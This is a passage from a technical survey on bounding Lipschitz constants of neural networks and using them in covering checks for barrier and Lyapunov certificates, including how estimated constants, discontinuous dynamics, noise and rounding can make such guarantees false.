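A ReLU network is linear on any region where no unit switches on or off, and its Lipschitz constant there is the norm of a single matrix. The exact Lipschitz constant of the whole network is the largest of these norms over all regions. A network with N hidden units has up to 2^N combinations of active units, and many of them may occur.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. Finding the combination of active units that stretches the input most is as hard as maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube. Exact computation is still possible for small networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes LipMIP, which represents the combination of active units with integer variables and finds the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded domain. This takes much more computation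 than multiplying the layer norms.

### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids much of the excess by treating several matrices together. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δv_i be the resulting difference in what hidden unit i receives, and Δz_i the difference in what it outputs. If the slope of the activation function always lies between 0 and 1, Δz_i lies between 0 and Δv_i, so

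Δz_i·(Δv_i − Δz_i) ≥ 0.

To prove that a network with one hidden layer has Lipschitz constant at most √ρ, LipSDP looks for numbers λ_i ≥ 0 such that

‖W_2Δz‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2·Σ λ_i·Δz_i·(Δv_i − Δz_i) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δz, where Δv = W_1Δx. In the actual network the sum is never negative, so ‖W_2Δz‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², which is the Lipschitz condition. The left side is quadratic in Δx and Δz, so the inequality holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The entries of that matrix are linear in ρ and the λ_i. Finding the smallest ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem for which standard solvers exist.

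For the clip block, both units receive the same change Δx. With λ_1 = λ_2 = 1 and ρ = 1, the left side simplifies to

−(Δx − Δz_1 − Δz_2)²,

which is never positive. LipSDP therefore proves the exact constant, 1. Bounding the ten blocks separately and multiplying the results again gives 1. Fazlyab and colleagues split deep networks into groups of layers in the same way, to save time.

They propose a more accurate version with one λ per unit and a faster version with one λ per layer. A third version adds constraints that link pairs of units, but it is unsound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids it because of published counterexamples. The added constraint assumes that Δz_1 − Δz_2 lies between 0 and Δv_1 − Δv_2, which is false for the clip block. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the input of both units by 1, so Δv_1 − Δv_2 = 0. But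 only the first unit's output rises, so Δz_1 − Δz_2 = 1.

Even the sound versions ignore the biases, which limits how tight they can be. The function relu(x − 1) − relu(−x − 1) is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 outside, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Changing both biases from −1 to +1 makes both units active between −1 and 1, where the slope becomes 2. Both functions have the same weights, so a bound that uses only the weights must be at least 2 for both.

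This also affects how to interpret LipSDP's reported accuracy. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, Fazlyab and colleagues found their bounds close to ‖W_K·…·W_1‖, which they treat as a lower bound on the true constant. For a ReLU network, this norm is a valid lower bound if all units can be active at once. In the example with biases of −1, they cannot, and the norm is 2 although the true constant is 1. The result still shows that a method that ignores the biases could improve little on these bounds.

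LipSDP's running time rises steeply with network size. Fazlyab and colleagues ran it on networks with one hidden layer, using one λ per unit, and it took 5 seconds for 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000.

### Faster semidefinite bounds

Later methods break the large matrix condition into smaller ones. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) does so without changing the bound. In *ECLipsE*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) split the condition into one per layer and choose the λ_i layer by layer, from input to output. They look ahead only to the next matrix at each step, so the final bound can be larger than LipSDP's. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the optimisation in each layer with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani report that their methods run up to several thousand times faster than earlier ones on deep networks, with bounds that are close or better.

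ECLipsE-Fast sets λ with a formula that doesn't use the next weight matrix, so its bound can be loose. It gives a bound of √2 for one clip block and 32 for ten, while the slower version recovers the true constant, 1, up to the solver's tolerance. In two dimensions, a bound of 32 still requires about a thousand times as many samples as necessary, though the product of the layer norms would require about a million times as many.

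*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) applies these methods to neural networks in feedback loops. It notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, and that newer variants often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the product of the layer norms still takes much less computation for large networks.

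### Local constants

The covering check needs only a Lipschitz constant that holds between each sample and the states it covers. Many ReLU units never switch between active and inactive within the small region around a sample, and the biases determine which ones.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, use this information for a ball of radius δ around a chosen input. They go through the network one layer at a time:

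1. Compute what each unit receives at the centre of the ball, and a Lipschitz bound for that quantity. In the first layer this bound is the length of the unit's row of weights.
2. Multiply the bound by δ to get a range for what the unit can receive anywhere in the ball.
3. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation function on that range. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if the whole range is positive and slope 0 if it is all negative.
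4. Use these slopes in place of 0 and 1 in the semidefinite condition, and pass the result on to the next layer.

On the interval from −1/2 to 1/2, both units of relu(x − 1) − relu(−x − 1) receive inputs between −1.5 and −0.5. Both are inactive, so the local Lipschitz constant is zero, whereas the global LipSDP bound is 2.

The time grows in proportion to the number of layers. In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, the bound approached the norm of the network's derivative at the centre as the ball shrank, and no valid bound can be lower than that norm. Their general rule for the slopes is correct, but their formula for tanh is wrong when the range contains zero. It uses the slope at the endpoint nearer zero as the maximum. For a range from −1 to 1 this gives 0.42, but the true maximum is 1, at zero. Code that follows the formula could return a bound that is too small.

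In the covering check, a sample x_i whose cell has radius τ_i needs a slack of L_i·τ_i, where L_i is a local Lipschitz constant valid throughout the cell. For the term B(f(x)), the constant of B must also hold on a ball of radius L_f·τ_i around the next state f(x_i). Each cell needs its own bound, so a fast formula may be more useful than a slightly tighter one. Bounding the whole condition over each cell also accounts for the cancellation between B(f(x)) and B(x).

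### Networks built with a prescribed constant

An engineer can also choose the Lipschitz constant before training and build a network that cannot exceed it. Anand and Zamani's training method needs a final check that the chosen bound holds, but a network doesn't need this check if every layer has Lipschitz constant 1 by construction. The simplest way to build such layers is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Another is to use orthogonal layers, whose matrices preserve length in as many directions as their shape allows.

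Normalising a network after training does not help the certificate. If the engineer normalises the ten clip blocks and rescales the biases to match, the network computes g(x)/1,024. The guaranteed constant falls from 1,024 to 1, but the output shrinks by the same factor, so s/L is unchanged.

Training under the constraint can do better, because the excess depends on the weights as well as on the function. The formula

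1 − relu(1 − relu(x))

also clips x to [0, 1]. Its three weights are 1, −1 and −1, so here the layer-norm product is exactly 1.

A ReLU network whose layers have norm at most 1 cannot compute some functions, such as |x|. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the network would have to pass on every change in its input without shrinking it. A unit that switched off would remove part of the change, so the units that carry the change could never switch. The network would then be linear in x, but |x| is not. This limitation matters for certificates because a Lyapunov function on a line also falls on one side of the equilibrium and rises on the other.

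A sandwich layer places one matrix before the activation function and another after it, and constrains the two together. The product of their norms can therefore exceed 1 when their combined effect is smaller. Sandwich layers can represent both |x| and the original clip block with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train Lyapunov functions and controllers built from such layers for continuous-time systems. The conditions for these systems involve the gradient of V, but with smooth activation functions the known layer norms also give explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives of V, which make verification faster. They acknowledge that their networks can represent fewer functions than unconstrained ones, but argue that this matters less for Lyapunov functions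 because any Lyapunov function can be scaled down to meet a prescribed Lipschitz constant. They are right that a valid certificate still exists after scaling, but scaling doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to verify it.

### Logarithmic certificates

The work described so far aims to tighten the bound for a given network. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) also changes the certificate so that it does not need to be as steep.

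They study systems with random noise and want to prove that, with probability at least p, a trajectory reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set. The usual certificate is a positive function V that is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − p), its expected value must fall by a fixed amount at each step. As with Salamati and colleagues' barriers for random systems, these conditions limit the probability of reaching the unsafe set first to 1 − p.

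For p = 99.9999 percent, V must rise from 1 to a million between the initial and unsafe sets. In one of their benchmarks, a linear system with two state variables, these sets are 1.15 apart, so every valid V has a Lipschitz constant of at least 870,000, and a better method of computing the constant cannot reduce that minimum.

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate instead. Let U = log V. Then U is at most 0 on the initial set and at least log(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe set, which is 13.8 for the same p. The minimum constant falls to 12. The condition on the average becomes

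log E[exp(U(next state))] ≤ U(x) − ε

for some ε > 0, where E is the average over the noise.

The covering argument applies directly to this condition. Let K = L_U·L_f·(1 + L_π). Moving from a sample to a state within distance τ raises U at the next state by at most Kτ, whatever the noise, so the exponential grows by a factor of at most e^{Kτ}. This factor can be pulled out of the average, and its logarithm is Kτ, so this side of the inequality needs a slack of Kτ. On the other side, interval arithmetic bounds U(x) over each cell.

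A direct check on V = exp(U) with one global constant would use K/(1 − p) instead, because the exponential is steepest where V is largest. Badings and colleagues give an example with p = 99.99 percent, K = 20 and U = 5, so V is 148.4. At τ = 0.001, the logarithmic check requires the average of V at the next state to be below 145.5. The direct check requires it to be below −51.6, which is impossible because V is positive. To get the same threshold as the logarithmic check, the direct check would need a grid more than 60 times finer along each axis.

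Taking the logarithm makes the condition on the average stricter than it would be for U itself, because log E[exp(U)] is never smaller than the average of U. In the experiments, the benefit of the smaller constant outweighed this.

### Weighted norms

Badings and colleagues also tighten the layer-norm product in two steps. They measure distance as the sum of absolute coordinate differences, so a matrix's norm is its largest column sum of absolute values. Their example is a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first weight matrix has rows (4, −1) and (−1, 1), and the second is the row (1, 2). Their norms are 5 and 2, so the product is 10.

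The first input affects the first hidden unit most, but that unit has only half as much influence on the output as the other one. The product bound uses the larger output weight, 2, for both units. Weighted norms count each unit according to its influence. The best choice of weights amounts to multiplying the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output, then adding the results for each input. This gives 4·1 + 1·2 = 6 for the first input and 1·1 + 1·2 = 3 for the second, so the bound falls from 10 to 6, the larger of the two sums.

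The second step uses the identity relu(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term is linear, so for that half the two matrices can be multiplied before taking the norm, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. The product matrix is (2, 1), with norm 2. Averaging this with the 6 for the other half gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4. This is the exact constant, because the slope in the first coordinate is 4 when only the first unit is active.

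For the clip block, the product matrix is zero and the bound is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is again exact. The formula has 2^{K−1} terms for K weight matrices, but the networks in their experiments have three hidden layers of 128 units, so there are only eight terms.

After a one-time setup of 0.2 seconds, the calculation took 0.0002 seconds. Badings and colleagues compared it with LipBaB, a solver that narrows the range between an upper and a lower bound until it finds the exact constant. LipBaB took half a second to produce its first bound, which was 40 percent larger on average, and usually needed more than 100 seconds to improve on theirs. For the pendulum certificates at 99.9999 percent, their bound averaged 120, while LipBaB narrowed the true constant to between 67 and 81 in ten minutes, so their bound was 1.5 to 1.8 times too large. For the linear system, their bound was 84 and LipBaB's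 lower bound was 15, so theirs could be up to 5.5 times too large.

### Results against earlier Lipschitz-based verification

Badings and colleagues ran their verifier with both improvements, with each one alone, and with neither, to measure their separate effects. The version with neither uses essentially the same check as an earlier Lipschitz-based verifier, in their own implementation. They ran each setting ten times with a 30-minute limit and counted it as a failure if three or more runs did not finish. The table gives the highest probability each version proved on the two-dimensional benchmarks and the average time.

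| Benchmark | Neither | Tighter bounds only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.99% (545 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% (668 s) | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 90% (191 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99% (391 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

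The logarithm accounts for most of the gain at high probabilities, as expected from the minimum constants. In the harder layout, the initial and unsafe sets are only 0.4 apart, so even the logarithm of the certificate must be steep. The verifier needed both improvements to get above 99 percent there.

In three dimensions, the combined method proved 99.9999 percent for a triple integrator in about eight minutes. For a planar robot it reached 99.99 percent, while the other three versions failed even at 80 percent. In four dimensions, on a simulated drone, it proved 99.99 percent in only five of ten runs, with a 90-minute limit.

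## What can make a deterministic guarantee false?

The covering lemma is a theorem, so if a certificate passes the covering check and is still invalid, at least one input to the check was wrong. The lemma requires a finite Lipschitz constant L at least as large as the true one, and exact values of c at the samples. In practice, engineers estimate L from data and may get a value that is too small. If a machine hits a wall, its motion can change discontinuously, and then there may be no finite L. Sensor noise and rounding cause errors in the values of c.

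### The largest observed slope

The guarantee can be false if the Lipschitz constant is estimated from samples. When the dynamics f are unknown, an engineer can estimate L_f by running the system from many pairs of states and taking the largest ratio ‖f(x) − f(y)‖/‖x − y‖. Every such ratio is at most L_f, so the estimate is a lower bound, but the proof needs an upper bound. Estimating L for c directly avoids the looseness of the composition bound but also gives only a lower bound.

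In the bump example, c is −0.5 at all 21 samples, so every ratio between samples is zero. With L = 0, the required slack is zero, so the check accepts the invalid certificate. Multiplying the largest ratio by a safety factor doesn't help, because the result is still zero. *On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization* (Hansen, Jaumard and Lu, 1992) describes a class of functions for which a search based on such a multiple misses the optimum, however large the safety factor. For this reason, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) instead fits a probability density to the observed ratios and estimates where the density ends.

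Estimating the Lipschitz constant from randomly drawn pairs gives a guarantee about most pairs, not all. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses the result that, after (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) random draws, we can be confident at level 1 − δ that at most a share ε of all pairs has a ratio above the estimate. It concludes that the estimate is probably close to the true constant, which does not follow because the remaining pairs can be arbitrarily steep. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires 1,382 pairs. In the bump example, only about 0.16 percent of uniformly drawn pairs have a ratio above 10, so there is about a 10 percent chance that none of the 1,382 does. In that case the estimate is at most 10, the required slack is at most 0.5, and the invalid certificate passes.

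### Extrapolating to the largest slope

The most widely used estimator in this literature comes from Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*. It tries to infer the true maximum from the way large ratios are distributed:

1. Draw n pairs of points, with the two points of each pair at most δ apart, and compute the ratio for each pair.
2. Keep the largest of the n ratios.
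3. Repeat this m times to obtain m maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.

Under a reverse Weibull distribution, a maximum is at most w with probability exp(−((γ − w)/σ)^k), for w below the endpoint γ. If the observed maxima cluster below some value, the fitted γ is slightly above them.

The choice of distribution is based on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the maxima of ever larger batches, suitably rescaled, converge to a distribution, it belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) argues that the limit must be reverse Weibull, because the ratios are bounded by L and only that family is bounded above. But bounded ratios can also lead to a Gumbel limit, for example if the probability of a ratio within t of L is proportional to e^(−1/t),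 which makes ratios near L extremely rare.

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) therefore tests whether the reverse Weibull distribution fits the observed maxima, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 percent level. Passing means the maxima are consistent with the distribution, but it is little evidence about the range between the largest observed ratio and L, where there are no data. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) also adds a confidence interval to the fitted endpoint, so the result exceeds the true maximum with a chosen probability. That probability is correct only if the distribution of the maxima has converged to the fitted family.

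The estimate is guaranteed to converge to L only in the limit, as δ goes to zero and n and m go to infinity. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) chooses its samples adaptively instead of drawing them uniformly, but its guarantees are also asymptotic. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes drawing the pairs from recorded data. A fixed data set doesn't meet the conditions for convergence, because an engineer can redraw pairs indefinitely but can't bring them closer together than the recorded points are.

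No estimator can turn a finite sample into an upper bound on L without a further assumption. For any finite data set and any number K, a bump steeper than K can fit between the data points without changing any observed value. The estimator returns the same number with or without the bump, so for any finite estimate, some function fits the data and has a larger constant. Random sampling does not remove the problem, because the bump can be narrow enough for the draws to miss it. If the bump in the example keeps its height of 0.6 but is only 0.0001 wide, its slope is 12,000, and 10,000 very close pairs placed uniformly at random all miss it with a probability of about 61 percent.

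A bound on how fast the slope of c changes would be enough to bound L from samples. Suppose c is defined on a line segment, its slope changes at a rate of at most M, and the samples are h apart and include both ends of the segment. By the mean value theorem, the change in c between two neighbouring samples, divided by h, equals the slope of c somewhere between them. Elsewhere in that gap the slope differs by at most Mh, so L is at most the largest of these ratios in absolute value, plus Mh. But M must then come from knowledge of the system, as L did before.

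### Certificates that rest on estimated constants

In *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies*, Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei (2025) claim a "correctness guarantee" for networks with infinitely many subsystems, such as rooms in a building. They estimate their Lipschitz constants by Wood and Zhang's method and state in a footnote that they assume the estimates are accurate.

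Their published numbers show how much depends on this assumption. In the building example, the function for each room is 0.0153x⁴ − 0.7x² − 0.7, where the temperature x lies between 10 and 13 degrees. The estimated Lipschitz constant is 116.2564, which is exactly the derivative at 13. The estimator therefore worked, but it wasn't needed because the formula is known. For the decrease condition, which involves the unknown dynamics, the estimate is 55.5, and the check would still pass if the true constant were 54 times the estimate. This margin makes the conclusion much more credible than if the check had barely passed, though it doesn't prove it. Other work that relies on estimates could report the same factor.

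In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume in their theorem that a valid Lipschitz constant is known, though it need not be tight. They call this assumption reasonable because many methods estimate the constant from data, citing Wood and Zhang among others. But an estimate that may be too low does not satisfy the assumption, so a guarantee that relies on one is no longer deterministic.

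*Spatiotemporal Tubes for Temporal Reach-Avoid-Stay Tasks in Unknown Systems* (2024) uses the estimator for the edges of a moving tube that the state must stay inside. The engineer has a formula for these edges, as with Zaker and colleagues' room function, and could bound their slope directly. Certified bounds also exist for neural networks, so usually only the unknown dynamics need an estimate.

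### Dynamics that jump

A system that collides with something may have no finite Lipschitz constant. If f jumps by J across a surface, then for two states at distance δ on opposite sides, the ratio of the change in f to the distance is about J/δ, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. The estimator still returns a finite number. If some of the sampled pairs straddle the surface, the engineer may notice that the largest ratio doubles whenever δ is halved, but otherwise this warning sign doesn't appear. A kink, such as a motor reaching its torque limit, doesn't cause this problem because f stays continuous and keeps a finite constant.

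*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies what happens when sampling misses a jump. It examines code world models, which are programs that a language model writes to predict a system's next state. If a program reproduces a sample of observed transitions, a planner uses it to choose actions.

One of his test systems is a cart on a line with a wall, and the cart's velocity drops to zero when it hits the wall. A small reward lies on the left and a large one behind the wall, where the cart cannot go. A program that leaves out the wall is exact everywhere else. With the wall at position 8, only 1.14 percent of random runs touch it, so there is about a 63 percent chance that 40 runs all miss it and the faulty program is accepted. With this program, the planner drove the cart into the wall in all 20 test episodes. Its average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same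 planner with a correct model.

Aguilar Martín also had language models write the programs. For the cart and for a pendulum with a hard stop, every sample without a contact led to an accepted program that lacked the rule. When the sample included a contact, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. In two dimensions, where the obstacle was a region of the plane, none of their 156 attempts recovered the rule.

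A Lipschitz bound on both the program and the real system would prevent such isolated errors, by the same ball argument as for random samples. If both have Lipschitz constant at most L, their difference has constant at most 2L, so an error of size η > ε at one point stays above the tolerance ε throughout the ball of radius (η − ε)/(2L) around that point.

Aguilar Martín used this argument to compute a coverage certificate for the cart. With high confidence, the certificate excludes any error as large as the wall's if both models have a Lipschitz constant of at most 5.77. The real wall has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the certificate does not exclude the error that actually occurs. It also covers few of the states that matter to the planner, since only 1.9 percent of the faulty planner's queries to its model fell in the region that the random runs had covered densely enough.

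A grid doesn't have this second weakness because it covers the whole domain evenly, but the covering lemma still fails if c jumps. If the engineer knows the surface where c jumps, they can align the cells with it, as in Bobiti and Lazar's method. If they know only that c jumps by at most J, they can add J to the required slack, as long as the line segment from any state to its nearest sample crosses the surface at most once.

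A jump in f need not cause a jump in c. The cart's next position is the smaller of the wall's position and the position it would have reached by rolling freely, so it changes continuously and only the velocity jumps. If the barrier is smooth and depends only on position, c therefore still has a finite Lipschitz constant at the wall.

### Noisy measurements

Measurement errors are easier to handle if they have a known bound. Suppose the recorded state x̂_i is within e_x of the true one and the recorded next state ŷ_i is within e_y of the true next state. The engineer can compute only

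ĉ_i = B(ŷ_i) − (1 − α)·B(x̂_i).

Let x be any state within τ of x̂_i. It is within τ + e_x of the true sampled state, so f(x) is within L_f·(τ + e_x) + e_y of ŷ_i. This gives

c(x) ≤ ĉ_i + Lτ + L_B·(L_f·e_x + e_y),

where L is the composition bound. The last term is the extra slack that the noise requires.

In the running example with n = 2, L_B = 2√2 and L_f = 1/2. If both errors are at most 0.01, the check needs about 0.042 of extra slack. Noise can also make ĉ_i worse than the true value by the same amount, so a pass is certain only if Lτ ≤ s − 0.085. Meeting this condition increases the grid from 64 samples to 100. If the errors can reach 0.06, the two allowances together exceed the true slack of 1/2, and no grid, however fine, is certain to pass. If the noise has no finite bound, as with Gaussian noise, the guarantee can only be probabilistic.

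Noise also distorts estimates of L_f. If two measured next states are each off by up to 0.001, they can appear up to 0.002 farther apart than they are. When the original states are 0.001 apart, this error can add as much as 2 to the ratio of the distances. The extreme-value estimator needs δ to go to zero, where noise distorts the ratio most.

### Derivatives from finite differences

In continuous time, the decrease condition involves g(x) = ∇B(x)·f(x), the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. Without a formula for f, the engineer can estimate g by recording the state at two times h apart and dividing the change in B by h. This quotient is the average of g over that interval, but the condition must hold at every moment.

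Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, bound the difference. Let M_f and M_B be upper bounds on ‖f‖ and ‖∇B‖. Then ∇B·f has Lipschitz constant K = M_B·L_f + M_f·L_∇B, and the state moves at most M_f·h during the step. So g varies by at most K·M_f·h, and Rickard and colleagues require this much extra slack. Half is enough, because any moment in the step is on average at most h/2 away from the others.

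They apply the bound to barrier networks trained on whole trajectories. Their guarantee for new trajectories is probabilistic, and in their jet-engine example they too estimate Lipschitz constants with Wood and Zhang's method.

A shorter time step reduces this allowance but amplifies noise. If each value of B is off by up to e, the quotient is off by up to 2e/h, so the total extra slack is

K·M_f·h/2 + 2e/h.

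The best time step is h = 2√(e/(K·M_f)), which still leaves a total extra slack of 2√(e·K·M_f). For f(x) = −x and V(x) = ‖x‖² on the square [−1, 1]², with position errors of up to 0.001, K·M_f = 8 and e is about 0.0028, so the extra slack is about 0.30. V falls at the rate 2‖x‖², which exceeds 0.30 only at states more than 0.39 from the origin. Decrease therefore cannot be certified closer to the equilibrium than that, even before allowing for the gaps between samples.

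### Rounding errors

Rounding can make the guarantee false even when L is correct and the measurements are exact. The computer that evaluates a network rounds after nearly every operation. The rounded function is not Lipschitz, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can change how a value is rounded and move the output by a fixed amount. Increasing L therefore can't account for rounding.

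Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates caused by rounding. He studied image classifiers, for which the check resembles a covering check with a single sample. The margin is the network's score for its chosen class minus its score for another class. If the margin exceeds Lε for every other class, no image within distance ε should receive a different label. The certifier he tested computes in exact rational arithmetic and has been formally proved correct, but the proof assumes the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

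For three ordinary networks, Murray found counterexamples only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. He then deliberately added a constant of a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, and they leave the certifier's Lipschitz bound unchanged because it does not depend on biases. But in 32-bit arithmetic, adding and subtracting such large numbers makes the rounding errors about a million times larger.

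The altered digit classifier still labelled 98.3 percent of test images correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at the standard radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network labelled differently. On the other two networks, he refuted 204 and 370 certificates. The search could miss counterexamples, so the true counts of false certificates may be higher.

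His corrected check requires

computed margin − Lε − E_centre − E_ball > 0,

where E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself and E_ball bounds it at every image within ε. The proof goes from the computed margin to the exact one at the centre, uses the Lipschitz bound in exact arithmetic to reach the other image, and then returns to the computed margin there. Murray bounds the errors layer by layer. Each layer amplifies the error it receives by roughly the norm of its weight matrix and adds a new error proportional to the size of the numbers it handles. He also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

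The corrected check rejected every certificate that he had refuted. It reduced the share of certified images only from 95.7 to 95.5 percent on the original digit classifier. The share fell from 46 to 19 percent on a network for small colour photographs, although using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 33 percent. The check certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic.

The certificate B appears only in the proof and can be treated as an exact function, so its rounding error matters only at the points where the engineer evaluates it. But a neural controller runs on the machine, so its rounding error changes the real next state everywhere. If the controller's output is off by at most E, and L_u bounds how fast the next state changes with the control input, the check needs extra slack of L_B·L_u·E.

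Rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic can also make a guarantee false. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding L, τ and the values c(x_i) up and the available slack down, so that every rounding makes the check harder to pass. In the running example with four samples, L and τ are both √2/2, or about 0.707107, so the required slack is Lτ = 0.5. Rounding both to the nearest fourth decimal gives 0.7071 and a product of 0.49999, which is slightly too small. Rounding both up to 0.7072 gives 0.50013, which is safe.

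The same precaution applies to matrix norms. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the norm from below, so it can return a value that is too small. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the norm, and does this 12 times. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the norm, and undoes the squaring with 12 further square roots. For a matrix with 512 rows, the sum of squares can overestimate the norm by a factor of up to 22.6 before those 12 roots, which reduce the error to less than 0.1 percent. Murray also adds a bound on the rounding error at every step, so the result is never too small. Computing the norms for the photograph network took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours in exact rational arithmetic.

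## Why does the number of samples grow exponentially with dimension?

With a valid Lipschitz constant and correct rounding, the covering check is sound for any number of state variables, but as variables are added it soon needs more samples than a computer can evaluate. A grid with m cells per axis has m^n cells, where n is the number of variables sampled, so each extra variable multiplies the size of the grid by m. If the check also needs a grid over the control inputs, n includes them, so a system with six state variables and two inputs has an exponent of eight. As Samari and colleagues explain, researchers developed certificates partly to avoid dividing the state space into cells, but a covering check requires that division again.

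### Counting samples in the running example

In n dimensions the condition c(x) = −‖x‖²/4 − 1/2 still has a true slack of 1/2, and its exact constant, the length of its gradient at a corner of the box, is L = √n/2. The grid formula then gives

m ≥ √n·(√n/2)/(1/2) = n,

or n^n samples. For the composition bound, L_B = 2√n and L_f = 1/2, so L = 2√n. This requires 4n cells per axis and (4n)^n samples.

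| State variables n | Exact constant, n^n | Composition bound, (4n)^n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 46,656 | about 1.9 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 10^10 | about 10^16 |

Preciado's two-dimensional check evaluated about eight million points a second. At that speed, 10^10 points take about 20 minutes and 10^16 take about 40 years. A ten-dimensional condition would probably take longer to evaluate at each point.

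The composition bound is four times too large whatever the dimension, which multiplies the number of samples by 16 for n = 2 and by about a million for n = 10. Requiring the faster decrease B(f(x)) ≤ B(x)/2 − 1/4 halves the slack and so raises the number of samples for n = 10 with the exact constant from 10^10 to about 10^13.

In this example, the number of samples grows faster than exponentially because the number of cells per axis also increases with n. Two cells per axis are enough for n = 2 and would give only 1,024 samples in ten dimensions, but n = 10 requires ten cells per axis, or 10 billion samples. The number per axis grows in proportion to n because two factors of √n multiply. The corner of a cell is √n times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is, and L also grows like √n because the corners of the box, where c is steepest, move away from the origin as n increases.

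### Why the samples must cover the domain

In the worst case, no verifier can manage with fewer samples if its only information about c is a Lipschitz constant L and the values at the samples.

Suppose every sample returns the value −s. One function that fits these data is the constant −s, which satisfies the condition everywhere. Another is

u(x) = min_i (−s + L·‖x − x_i‖).

Between any two states, each term in the minimum changes by at most L times the distance between them, so u has Lipschitz constant L too. At a sample x_j, the j-th term equals −s and no other term is smaller, so u agrees with the data. But at any state farther than s/L from every sample, all the terms are positive, so u is positive.

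If such a state exists, the data fit both a valid condition and an invalid one, u. A sound verifier cannot accept these data, because it would then also accept u. So it can accept only if the balls of radius s/L around the samples cover X, which is what the covering check requires for these data.

Choosing the samples one at a time does not help. An adaptive method chooses each sample based on the earlier values, which are all −s for the constant function. Since u also equals −s at those samples, the method chooses the same samples for u and gives the same answer.

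Hokanson and Constantine (2019) use a more general form of the function u in *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science*. They prove that the number of evaluations needed to approximate every function with Lipschitz constant L to within ε equals the smallest number of balls of radius ε/L, centred in the domain, that cover it. The uncertainty between samples is greatest when all sampled values are equal, as in the proof above.

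*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) compares finding a maximum with proving that it is one. For a constant function, any single evaluation finds the maximum. Proving that no other value is more than ε higher takes about (L/ε)^n evaluations, because a bump could lie between the samples. Similarly, a learned certificate can be valid after little training but still take many samples to verify.

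### Random samples and the same lower bound

The scenario bound requires the same number of draws in any dimension, but it allows some violations. To rule out all violations for a fixed certificate with the exact constant and n = 10, the random-sampling formula requires about 5.7 × 10¹¹ draws for a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶. This is 57 times the number of points in the grid.

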